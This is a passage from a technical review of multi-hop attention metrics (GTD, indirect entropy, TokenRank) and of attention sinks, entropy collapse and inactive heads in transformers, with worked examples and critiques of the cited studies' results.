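In the last row of the table, each token divides its attention between two others whose onward paths don't meet. A walk can therefore be at any of four tokens after two steps, eight after three and sixteen after four. The squared entries in each row of A add up to 0.5, and those in each row of G add up to 0.318, so GTD is 0.318/0.818, or 0.389. If each token divided its attention among four such tokens instead of two, GTD would be 0.20.

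GTD is therefore low when paths spread out to new tokens and high when they lead back to the same ones, which is nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. For example, a head that attends to the two previous tokens divides its attention just as evenly as a head that attends to two scattered tokens. In two to four steps, the local head reaches only seven different tokens and scores 0.687, while the scattered head reaches 28 and scores 0.389.

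The same calculation shows that a low GTD does not indicate collapse. If each token puts all its attention on a single token, the head's ordinary attention entropy is zero, and a walk from a given token can be in only one place after any given number of steps. The squared entries in each row of G then sum to between 2.00, when the destinations all differ, and 5.95, when they are all the same, so GTD lies between 0.666 and 0.856. Lee and colleagues associate values below about 0.5 with worse performance, but a head can score that low only if it spreads a good part of its attention over several tokens.

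GTD rises and then falls as a head moves its weight from the previous token to the first token of the text, forming an attention sink. It is 0.67 when all the weight is on the previous token, 0.90 when the split is even, and 0.86 when all the weight is on the first token. A value slightly above 0.85 could come from a head with a partial sink, a complete sink, or uniform attention, or from a head in which each token attends only to itself.

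Squaring also lets a few concentrated rows determine the result. One row with all its weight on a single token adds as much to ‖A‖² as 100 rows that each spread their weight evenly over 100 tokens. If some tokens attend only to themselves while the rest attend broadly, GTD mostly describes the self-attending tokens.

GTD values also depend heavily on the settings. For a head with A² = A and a discount of 0.9, GTD is 0.45 when K is 2, 0.75 when K is 3 and 0.86 when K is 4. GTD values therefore aren't comparable between studies with different settings, and a threshold from one can't be reused in another.

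### Comparison with other network measures

Lee and colleagues tested whether GTD agreed with two standard network analysis measures on texts from RACE-Middle, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams. For each head and text, they turned the attention matrix into a graph with a weight threshold of 0.0001 and analysed 40 of its tokens.

GTD had a correlation of 0.70 with the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a token are also connected to each other. Its correlation with betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest paths between other tokens pass through a given token, was −0.43. Lee and colleagues conclude that a high GTD indicates a graph with many global connections that doesn't rely on a few tokens as bridges.

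The clustering result could also reflect local connections rather than long-range information flow. In a tight cluster, two steps tend to lead to a token that one step could have reached, so indirect weight stays concentrated in the cluster. This raises GTD even if no information could travel far. Lee and colleagues describe the clustering coefficient as a measure of local clustering.

GTD has a practical advantage over the clustering coefficient when a graph is almost fully connected. In such graphs, the clustering coefficient barely varies and is sometimes undefined, because thresholding has removed the differences between strong and weak edges. GTD uses the weights themselves, so it is defined for every attention matrix.

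### What indirect entropy can separate

Indirect entropy distinguishes uniform attention from the two concentrated patterns with the same GTD. For 100 tokens, uniform attention has an indirect entropy of 4.61, while both concentrated patterns have 0. Indirect entropy can also differ between trained models with the same average GTD. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of BERT-Mini, changing the attention calculation to lower the weights on tokens that already receive a lot of attention in one version and raise them in the other. Both versions had an average GTD of 0.78, but their average indirect entropies were 2.56 and 1.40. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to even spreads over about 13 tokens and 4 tokens.

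However, indirect entropy cannot distinguish a head in which every token attends to itself from one in which every token attends to the same sink, because it is 0 for both. Each token gets its own value vector in the first head, while all tokens get the same vector in the second. The total attention each column of the attention matrix receives would distinguish them.

It's also unclear how much the extra hops add. Ordinary attention entropy, which uses only A, is 4.61 for uniform attention and 0 for the two concentrated heads, so it separates the same cases without matrix powers. Indirect entropy adds information when direct and indirect attention have different shapes. For example, a head that attends only to the previous token has an ordinary entropy of 0 but an indirect entropy of 1.09, because walks of different lengths end at different tokens.

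### TokenRank and the stationary distribution

GTD stops after four hops. If we keep multiplying, the rows of A^t usually converge to one common row π, which no longer depends on where the walk started. Another step leaves this row unchanged:

πA = π

This is the chain's stationary distribution, and each entry is the share of time a very long walk spends at the corresponding token. Erel and colleagues call the distribution TokenRank, after Google's PageRank, and use it to score each token's importance within a head.

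In the three-token example, π is [0.7, 0.2, 0.1]. A simpler way to rank tokens is to average each column of A, which gives [0.53, 0.20, 0.27]. The column averages put token 3 above token 2, but most of token 3's average comes from its attention to itself. TokenRank puts token 3 last because the walk spends 70% of its time at token 1 and never moves from there to token 3.

Erel and colleagues point out that adding a residual connection doesn't change the stationary distribution, since π(0.5A + 0.5I) = π. It only makes the walk converge more slowly. In the earlier example, rollout used the same matrix in all ten layers, so its rows were approaching the stationary distribution, [0.7, 0.2, 0.1]. Rollout of a real model multiplies different matrices, so its rows need not resemble the TokenRank of any single head.

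Every row-stochastic matrix has at least one stationary distribution, but TokenRank needs there to be only one and needs the powers of A to converge to it. Two conditions together guarantee this:

- **Irreducible:** a walk can get from any token to any other.
- **Aperiodic:** the walk is not locked into a cycle of fixed length.

If every token attends only to itself, the walk never moves and any distribution is stationary. If the tokens attend to one another in a circle, the uniform distribution is the only stationary one, but a walk from a given token keeps going round and never settles. Erel and colleagues fix both problems with the method that PageRank uses for web pages:

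A′ = αA + (1 − α)U

where U has 1/n in every entry and α is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the walk follows the attention weights with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random token. Every entry of A′ is positive, so both conditions hold.

Softmax without a mask already makes every entry positive, unless a very small weight rounds to zero. A causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the walk can't move forward and eventually stays at the first token. The stationary distribution therefore puts all its weight there for every head and every text, as in a deep rollout. Random jumps reduce this bias but don't remove it. For example, if each of three tokens attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, setting α to 0.85 gives scores of 81%, 12% and 7%. Erel and colleagues tested attention in image models without a causal mask, so their results don't establish that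 TokenRank is useful in decoder language models.

### Incoming and outgoing attention

The version described so far ranks tokens by incoming attention. To rank them by outgoing attention, Erel and colleagues divide each column of A by its sum, transpose the matrix and find the stationary distribution of the result. The walk then moves from a token to one of the tokens that attend to it.

In the three-token example, the outgoing scores are [0.2, 0.3, 0.5], so token 3 moves from last place to first. Erel and colleagues call a token with a high outgoing score a hub, meaning a token from which attention flows to others. With a causal mask and no random jumps, the outgoing scores would always put all the weight on the last token.

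Incoming TokenRank can distinguish a head where all tokens attend to one sink from a head where every token attends only to itself, two of the heads that both GTD and indirect entropy confuse. The sink gets nearly all the weight in the first head, while the random jumps make all the scores equal in the second. Uniform attention also gives equal scores, so TokenRank can't distinguish it from attention only to oneself, but indirect entropy can.

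### Testing TokenRank by masking tokens

Erel and colleagues tested whether TokenRank finds influential tokens by blocking image patches from receiving attention, starting with the highest-scoring patches in each head, and measuring how quickly classification accuracy fell. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four families of vision transformer. The ViT models were trained on labelled images, the CLIP models on captioned images, and the two DINO families on images alone.

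The table gives the area under the curve of remaining accuracy, relative to each model's original accuracy. Lower is better.

| Model family | Random | Centre patch | Column sum | Classification token | TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DINOv1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

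TokenRank did best in every family, but only DINOv2 showed a clear benefit from the extra steps. In the other three families, it beat the best one-step ranking by just 0.01.

The researchers blocked tokens only in the first half of each model's layers, because accuracy fell too steeply when they included more. They also never blocked the classification token, which had the highest score in almost every head and layer, because blocking it lowered accuracy so much that the methods became hard to compare. The experiment therefore tests only how well TokenRank orders the other tokens.

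Blocking a token also removes all its direct contributions to the head's output. A larger drop in accuracy shows that the ranking was better, but it doesn't show that information travelled along indirect paths inside the head.

### Using TokenRank for classification and image generation

Erel and colleagues also tested how much information TokenRank maps contain. They trained a linear classifier to recognise ten kinds of object from the maps of all layers and heads, without the image. With TokenRank maps, accuracy was 77.5% for DINOv1, 93.3% for DINOv2 and 76.1% for CLIP. With column sums, it was 75.5%, 91.3% and 75.8%. The classification token's attention gave higher accuracy than both in the DINO models, at 79.9% and 95.1%, but slightly lower accuracy in CLIP, at 74.9%. The classifier could recognise an object from its shape in the map, so these results don't show which patches the original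 model relied on.

In a third experiment, TokenRank replaced column sums in Self-Attention Guidance, a method for improving images generated without a text prompt. The method uses attention to choose important regions, blurs them, and steers the generator away from the blurred result. The table compares 50,000 images from each version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Inception Score measures the quality and variety of the images. FID and KID measure how far the images are from a set of real ones.

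| Method | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | KID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 16.32 | 45.77 | 0.018 |
| Guidance with column sums | 17.69 | 52.48 | 0.023 |
| Guidance with TokenRank | 18.37 | 50.14 | 0.021 |

TokenRank improved the guidance method on all three measures, but the generator still did best on FID and KID without any guidance.

### Taking two steps to outline an object

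Multiple hops helped most clearly when Erel and colleagues used attention to outline objects in images. They gave the image generator FLUX-Schnell a photograph and a word such as "cat", then used the attention between the word and the image patches to decide which patches belonged to the object. The test set had 4,276 images from 445 categories.

The table gives the average IoU, as a percentage, for walks of one to three steps from the word. The incoming version follows attention from the word to the patches it attends to, and the outgoing version follows it backwards to the patches that attend to the word.

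| Steps | Incoming | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.65 | 64.02 |
| 2 | 69.58 | 70.20 |
| 3 | 68.81 | 63.32 |

A second step increased the overlap in both directions, while a third reduced it. Erel and colleagues' explanation for the improvement is that patches in the same object tend to attend to one another. A walk that enters such a group tends to stay there for a while, so a second step adds parts of the object that the word didn't reach directly. Stray weights elsewhere don't reinforce each other. With more steps, the outgoing walk drifts towards hubs, which are usually in the background.

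Two outgoing steps gave a slightly lower IoU than Concept Attention, the best earlier method in the benchmark (70.20 against 71.04), but a higher mean average precision (94.29 against 90.45). Mean average precision doesn't require choosing a cut-off between object and background. Rollout scored 55.42 for IoU and 84.76 for mean average precision, but with a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

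Erel and colleagues use λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix, to identify heads with strong groups of tokens. A larger λ₂ means that the starting token influences the walk for more steps. In one DINOv1 head, λ₂ was 0.44 for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels. For the outlining task, they weighted each head by its λ₂ when averaging the heads. This gave an IoU of 70.20, compared with 70.02 for a simple average, so nearly all the improvement came from the second step.

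This experiment squares an average attention matrix rather than the matrix of a single head. The researchers combined the heads, then averaged the resulting matrices from ten layers and two stages of image generation. Squaring this average multiplies the layers together in both orders, so it includes paths from a later layer back to an earlier one, which cannot occur within a single run of the model. The second attention step makes the outlines more accurate, which is evidence about which patches belong together but not about the route information took through the model.

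## Finding collapsed heads layer by layer

Lee and colleagues proposed GTD partly to find the layers and heads in which attention has collapsed. But researchers use "collapse" for several conditions, and a measure that detects one can miss another. Some heads with extreme attention patterns are useful, and some with ordinary patterns contribute almost nothing.

### Four conditions called collapse

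In entropy collapse, each token puts nearly all its attention on very few tokens. In a sink head, every token attends mainly to the same contentless token. A uniform head spreads its attention almost evenly, so it can't select anything. An inactive head adds so little to the hidden states that removing it barely changes the model's output, whatever its attention weights look like.

The table shows an idealised matrix for each condition, using four tokens and no causal mask. Each cell lists one token's weights on tokens 1 to 4. Softmax never produces an exact 0 or 1, but trained heads can come close.

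| Reader | Concentrated | Sink | Uniform | Two tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Token 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Token 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

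The pattern in the last column could belong to a working head or an inactive one, depending on the value vectors. Suppose the working head's value vectors for the four tokens are (0.1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so token 1 has the short vector typical of a sink. In the inactive head, all four vectors are 20 times shorter.

The next table compares the measures. Sink mass is the average weight on token 1, and output norm is the average length of the head's output vector. GTD and indirect entropy use Lee and colleagues' settings. The last column is a judgement about the probable effect of removing a real head of each kind.

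| Head | Entropy | Sink mass | GTD | Indirect entropy | Output norm | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.5 | Can be large |
| Sink | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.1 | Usually small |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 0.5 | Depends on the layer |
| Two tokens each, working | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.2 | Can be large |
| Two tokens each, inactive | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.06 | Usually small |

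Entropy is 0 for both the concentrated head and the sink head, although the first passes different information to each position and the second passes almost nothing. GTD is the same for the sink head and the uniform head. The working and inactive heads differ only in output norm, because the other measures in the table use attention weights alone.

A head's output norm also doesn't show whether the model needs that head, since later layers may amplify a small output and a large output may duplicate what another head provides. Ablation tests this directly by removing the head and measuring how the model's performance changes.

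### Entropy collapse during training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues introduced the term "entropy collapse" in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023). They found that very low attention entropy accompanied unstable training in models for images, speech and translation. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

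To test whether low entropy could cause training instability, researchers multiplied a vision transformer's attention scores by ten partway through training. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this changes the attention weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, and lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.0005. Training became unstable when they made the change at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising. When they made it at epoch 50, the entropy rose again, but the model ended up less accurate than one trained without the change.

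Zhai and colleagues also prove that the entropy of a row can't be lower than

log(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β),  β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

Here T is the number of tokens, and σ limits how large the attention scores can get. σ is the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices multiplied by the largest singular value of XXᵀ, where X holds the incoming hidden states. With 100 tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.61. The lower bound is 2.48 for σ = 5 but only 0.05 for σ = 10, so moderate growth in the weights is enough to make collapse possible, though the bound doesn't show that it will happen.

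One remedy for collapsed heads rescales each weight matrix so that a single learned number controls its largest singular value. Seven of eight training configurations diverged with the original vision transformer, and none diverged with the remedy.

These results concern models that are failing to train, so they don't imply that a low-entropy head in a finished model is defective. A head that always attends to the previous token has very low entropy and may be working as it should. Entropy collapse also differs from rank collapse, in which the tokens' hidden states become alike. Zhai and colleagues note that the attention matrix keeps a high rank in entropy collapse. The concentrated matrix above, for example, has full rank.

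### Why heads form sinks

Xiao and colleagues explained sinks as a place for a head to put attention it doesn't need. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) also explained why the first token's value vectors become so small. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on artificial sequences of letters. The next letter usually depended only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the sequence repeated the letter that came just before that character.

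The head learned to attend to the preceding letter at these three triggers and to the start-of-text token everywhere else. Zeroing the attention layer made the model do worse than guessing at the repeated letters but didn't hurt its other predictions. The feed-forward block made those predictions by itself, so the head was dormant except at the triggers.

The attention sink at the start token and that token's small value vector reinforce each other during training. At a position where the head isn't needed, anything it adds is noise. If the start token has a small value vector, moving attention to it reduces the noise, so training increases its attention score. Once the token receives most of the attention, its value vector affects the predictions at all these positions, so training shrinks whatever part of the vector disturbs them.

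Guo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model, the start token's score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time if its value vector stays small and constant. But the simplified model also has optimal solutions without a strong sink, so the proof doesn't show that a sink must form. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, no sink formed in the one-layer model.

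OLMo-7B, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, showed a similar sequence of events. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stops rose quickly to above 90%, and the value vectors of these tokens later became much smaller than the others. This supports the explanation, although the measurements came from one prompt of two short sentences.

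### Searching a model for collapsed heads

A search for collapsed heads has five steps:

1. Choose many texts from the domains in which people will use the model, and keep their lengths similar. The maximum entropy of a row is log n for n tokens, so entropy isn't comparable between short and long texts.
2. Run the model and calculate each score for every head on every text.
3. Average the scores over the texts and arrange them in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Keep a record of how much each head's scores vary.
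4. Inspect the attention matrices, value vectors and output norms of heads with unusual scores.
5. Ablate those heads, separately and together, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

A head's scores should be computed on each text and then averaged, because averaging the attention matrices first can make a highly selective head look diffuse. Suppose a token puts all its attention on token 1 in one text and on token 2 in another. Its entropy is 0 in both texts, but the averaged matrix gives each token a weight of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69.

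Removing heads together matters because two heads may do the same job, like the two interchangeable words in the Shapley example.

The amount of computation also affects the choice of score. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention doesn't output the attention matrix, but one can still calculate the weight on the first token from totals the software already keeps. GTD needs the whole matrix and three matrix multiplications per head. For a 1,000-token text, that is about three billion elementary multiplications per head.

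### What Lee and colleagues found by layer and head

Lee and colleagues ran the scoring part of this procedure on 1,024 samples from RACE-Middle, a set of school reading questions. They compared GTD, entropy and indirect entropy across the layers of three small BERT models, ranging from 11 million parameters (four layers of four heads) to 41 million (eight layers of eight heads). In the unmodified models, entropy fell in the deeper layers, which they interpret as entropy collapse.

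They report that heads with a GTD of about 0.6 to 0.8 tended to go with better performance on downstream tasks. Heads below about 0.5 or above about 0.85 often went with worse performance or unstable training.

These limits come from observations of small models, each trained from a single random starting point, and nobody has validated them as a detector. Lee and colleagues don't give the number of heads in each range. A single head has no accuracy of its own, and they didn't ablate the unusual heads to test whether the models depended on them. The rates of false alarms and missed cases are therefore unknown.

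The limits also don't fit the condition they are supposed to detect. Complete entropy collapse can't bring GTD below 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.5 would never detect it. The upper limit of 0.85 is almost the same as the GTD of a sink or uniform head, which is 0.856. A nearly uniform head falls below 0.85 if its direct weights are just 5% more concentrated than its indirect ones, measured by their squares, so two heads that behave almost identically could end up on opposite sides of the limit.

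Whole-model averages give another counterexample. One modified version of BERT-Mini had an average GTD of 0.78, well inside the favourable range, but answered only 23% of the RACE-Middle questions correctly. The unmodified model had a GTD of 0.75 and answered 28% correctly.

GTD's correlations with the clustering coefficient (0.70) and betweenness centrality (−0.43) don't validate the limits either, mainly because neither graph measure is an established sign of a defective head. In separate linear fits, clustering would also explain only about 49% of the variation in GTD, and betweenness about 18%.

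The link with clustering also did not hold between versions of the same model. A different modification of BERT-Mini raised average GTD from 0.75 to 0.78 but lowered average clustering from 0.25 to 0.16. Lee and colleagues attribute this to many weak long-range connections that the clustering coefficient doesn't capture.

### Inactive heads in larger models

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ablation to check which of 12 scores find heads that a model can do without. They tested 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the scores measured attention on the first token, entropy, the length of value vectors or the length of the head's output. The other six were the same scores divided by their average for the layer.

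They treated low entropy as a possible sign that a head was inactive. They didn't treat high entropy this way, because early layers often spread their attention widely and tend to be important. For every question in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they zeroed the heads selected by a score. They then found how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table gives the results for some of the models and the average for all 14.

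| Model | Heads found by first-token attention | Heads found by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (DPO version) | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the right-hand column because it takes the best of 11 scores for each model. Still, a single score, the length of a head's output relative to the layer average, was the best for eight models and among the top three for 13. This is consistent with the diagnostic table, where attention weights alone could not separate working heads from inactive ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test GTD.

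First-token attention was also less stable across datasets. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the cut-off had to be 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On MMLU, the selected heads were mostly in later layers, including over 60% of layer 23's heads. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including over half of layer 3's heads. A map of sink heads from one dataset may therefore be wrong for another. The cut-offs for relative output length were much closer, at 0.457 and 0.435.

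Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found more support for the sink score. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly changed MMLU accuracy, while removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it.

High sink scores were most common in deeper layers, which may help explain why other researchers have often found those layers easier to prune. The early layers were less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, some had high sink scores, but accuracy still fell when Sok and colleagues removed their heads. In the other two models, removing early heads did little harm even though their sink scores were low.

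### The 2026 study of head collapse

In February 2026, Fu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, used "head collapse" for a condition of a whole layer, in which a few heads are highly active and the rest contribute little. They treat the sink as a gate that controls how much each head contributes. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

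output = (1 − A_sink) × (weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors)

where A_sink is the weight on the sink, and the weights in the average are rescaled to sum to 1. A head with a sink weight of 0.9 therefore passes on 10% of that average. Fu and colleagues define a head's importance as the mean of 1 − A_sink over all tokens.

Imbalance is the standard deviation of the heads' importance scores in each layer divided by their mean, averaged over the layers. If a layer's four heads have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the layer's imbalance is 1.15. Four equal scores would give an imbalance of 0.

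Imbalance increased during training in models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also mapped importance in models from the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families, using 500 mathematics problems, and found greater imbalance in larger models. The imbalance appeared even in models with explicit gates and no sink on the first token, so removing the sink doesn't necessarily balance the heads.

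Importance measures how much of a head's attention weight goes to tokens other than the sink. Like raw attention weights, it ignores the length of those tokens' value vectors, so a head with low importance can contribute more than one with high importance.

The formula also requires the sink's value vector to be negligible, which isn't true of every head. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vectors in every head of Qwen3-8B, the average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1, and MMLU accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.3%. This loss is substantial for this model, although they describe it as negligible. The average score didn't fall when they zeroed only the vectors in heads with an average sink weight above 0.75, so the approximation is safer for strong sink heads than for the others.

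Fu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens other than the first, such as punctuation, can also absorb surplus attention. When they do, a score based only on the first token overestimates how active the head is. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens that receive high attention but have small value vectors.

They also state that zeroing over 25% of heads preserves accuracy, citing Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues, but neither set of results supports this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 12.2% of heads on average and 20.6% at most within their 1% limit. Sok and colleagues found that at a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B lost less than one percentage point, but at a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

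### Idle heads that become active

A sink head may be useful because it is idle most of the time. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, counting from zero, attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, and zeroing its output had little effect on the model's predictions. On GitHub code, the head shifted its attention to other tokens, and zeroing it made the predictions much worse. A test on Wikipedia alone would have made the head appear dead.

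The experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fits this explanation, because they selected a new set of heads to zero for each question. Their average of 12.2% means that about an eighth of the heads were unnecessary for each question on average, not that the same eighth was always unnecessary, so it can't support the claim by Fu and colleagues that only a fixed subset of heads contributes.

Fu and colleagues have better evidence for that claim from their own 2-billion-parameter model, in which the same few heads were the most active across different datasets. They then trained models with an added penalty for unequal importance scores, and average benchmark accuracy rose by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points in all nine combinations of model size and attention design. This suggests the original training made poor use of some heads, but it doesn't show that every idle head was defective, because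 the penalty changed how all the heads developed.

An average over a general collection of texts can hide a specialised head. Suppose a head has a sink mass of 0.95 on prose and 0.20 on code, and 5% of the texts are code. Its average is 0.91, which looks like a permanent sink. The ablation test might also miss the head's role, since any damage to the predictions would be limited to the code. Scoring and ablating heads separately for each type of text would reveal the difference.

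## Whether multi-hop measures track model quality

Lee and colleagues report that GTD, which compares the size of a head's multi-hop matrix with that of its one-hop matrix, correlates strongly with a model's performance during training. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that changes steadily during training correlates with performance. When they changed the attention calculation, versions of the same model with equal GTD differed widely in accuracy.

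### Correlations during training

Lee and colleagues took 10 to 20 checkpoints of BERT-Mini, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They correlated average GTD with perplexity on WikiText and with accuracy on three tasks: the SST-2 film reviews, the RACE-Middle reading questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They also calculated a version of GTD across layers but gave no formula for it.

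| Performance measure | GTD within single heads | GTD across layers |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | −0.97 | −0.87 |
| SST-2 accuracy | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| RACE-Middle accuracy | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Information can travel from one layer to the next, but not several times through one head. If GTD tracked performance because information took longer routes, the version computed across layers should track it at least as well. It did worse on three of the four measures, although with so few checkpoints the differences could be due to chance.

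Such correlations arise easily. Suppose a model's accuracy at ten successive checkpoints is 50, 60, 66, 70, 73, 75, 76, 77, 78 and 78%. The correlation between accuracy and the checkpoint's number, from 1 to 10, is 0.90, even though the number contains no information about attention. Any other quantity that rose steadily would correlate with accuracy equally strongly.

All the correlations have p-values below 0.02, but the usual test assumes independent observations, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent because each develops from the one before. Correlating the changes between checkpoints, or comparing many training runs at the same step, would be more informative. Lee and colleagues also don't report how well ordinary attention entropy correlates with performance at the same checkpoints, so GTD may add no information beyond what entropy provides.

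In BERT-Small and BERT-Medium, the correlations were again above 0.5 in absolute value, except for HellaSwag in BERT-Small, where the sign reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that BERT-Small's four layers are too few to use the extra indirect connections. But BERT-Mini also has four layers, and its correlation on HellaSwag was positive.

### Changing attention with belief propagation

Belief propagation is an algorithm that passes messages between the variables of a probability model about their likely values, then uses those messages to update each variable's probabilities. Lee and colleagues apply one round of it to each attention matrix after the softmax, treating each row as one token's probabilities of attending to each of the others. Because this changes how the model computes attention, they trained every model from scratch.

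In their main version, BP-High, token j's new weight on token k is proportional to

A_jk × Π_{i≠j} [A_ik + e^λ(1 − A_ik)]

where λ sets the strength of the effect. It is 0.2 in BERT-Mini, 0.08 in BERT-Small and 0.05 in BERT-Medium. With λ = 0.2, a token i that ignores k contributes a factor of 1.22, and one that puts all its attention on k contributes a factor of 1. After each row is rescaled to sum to 1, popular tokens have lost weight to unpopular ones.

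The effect can be very large in a long text. Suppose each of 100 tokens puts half its attention on the first token. Each of the 99 factors for that token is then 9% smaller than the factor for a token that nobody attends to. Together they multiply the first token's weight by about 0.00008 relative to such a token, which practically removes the attention sink.

The formula for BP-High contains no multi-hop paths, although Lee and colleagues describe the method as adding multi-hop relationships to attention. Token j's new weight on k depends only on its old weight on k and on the other tokens' weights on k. If j's old weight on k is zero, its new weight is also zero, even if every token that j attends to attends to k.

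They also tested two variants:

- **BP-Low** replaces e^λ with e^−λ, so popular tokens gain weight.
- **BP-ElemMul** replaces A_ij with Σ_k A_ik A_jk, rescaled. Two tokens get a large weight on each other if they attend to the same tokens. This variant does add indirect connections, because neither token needs to have attended to the other.

Applying BP-High increased the time per batch when running the trained models by 41% in BERT-Mini, 64% in BERT-Small and 42% in BERT-Medium.

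### The variants as a test of GTD

The variants are a better test of GTD than the checkpoints, because they are different finished models. The table gives their averages on RACE-Middle.

| Model | Version | GTD | Indirect entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | Original | 0.75 | 2.20 | 28.48% |
| | BP-High | 0.78 | 2.56 | 29.53% |
| | BP-Low | 0.78 | 1.40 | 23.33% |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.77 | 2.43 | 29.89% |
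| BERT-Small | Original | 0.79 | 2.18 | 29.39% |
| | BP-High | 0.80 | 2.51 | 31.34% |
| | BP-Low | 0.80 | 1.80 | 28.76% |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.78 | 2.41 | 31.48% |
| BERT-Medium | Original | 0.75 | 2.17 | 31.34% |
| | BP-High | 0.79 | 2.52 | 33.77% |
| | BP-Low | 0.84 | 2.45 | 25.28% |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.78 | 1.87 | 33.15% |

In BERT-Mini, BP-High and BP-Low have the same average GTD, but their accuracies differ by more than six percentage points. Neither a favourable middle range for GTD nor any other rule based only on average GTD can explain this difference.

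The BP-Low version of BERT-Medium has the highest GTD in the table, 0.84, but it had learned very little. Besides its low score on RACE-Middle, it scored 0.12% on SQuAD, which asks for answers from a passage, and 32.74% on MNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

The correlation between GTD and accuracy is −0.28 across all 12 models, but 0.38 without the three BP-Low models. Indirect entropy tracks accuracy somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.45 across all 12 models. However, the BP-Low version of BERT-Medium has higher indirect entropy than the BP-ElemMul version but much lower accuracy.

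The results on other tasks also conflict with the checkpoint correlations. GTD had a correlation of 0.92 with SST-2 accuracy during BERT-Mini's training, but all three modified versions of BERT-Mini had a higher GTD than the original and a lower SST-2 accuracy (79.2% to 79.9%, compared with 81.9%). This comparison is approximate because the GTD values come from RACE-Middle texts. On SQuAD, Lee and colleagues found that the best variant had a relatively low GTD, and they concluded that the best level depends on the task. A user would therefore have to measure accuracy first to know which level to aim for.

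### Whether the accuracy figures are reliable

Each RACE question has four possible answers, so random guessing would average 25% accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Lee and colleagues give n as 1,024, but nearly all their accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,436. Even with 1,436 questions, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a 95% margin of about ±2.4 points.

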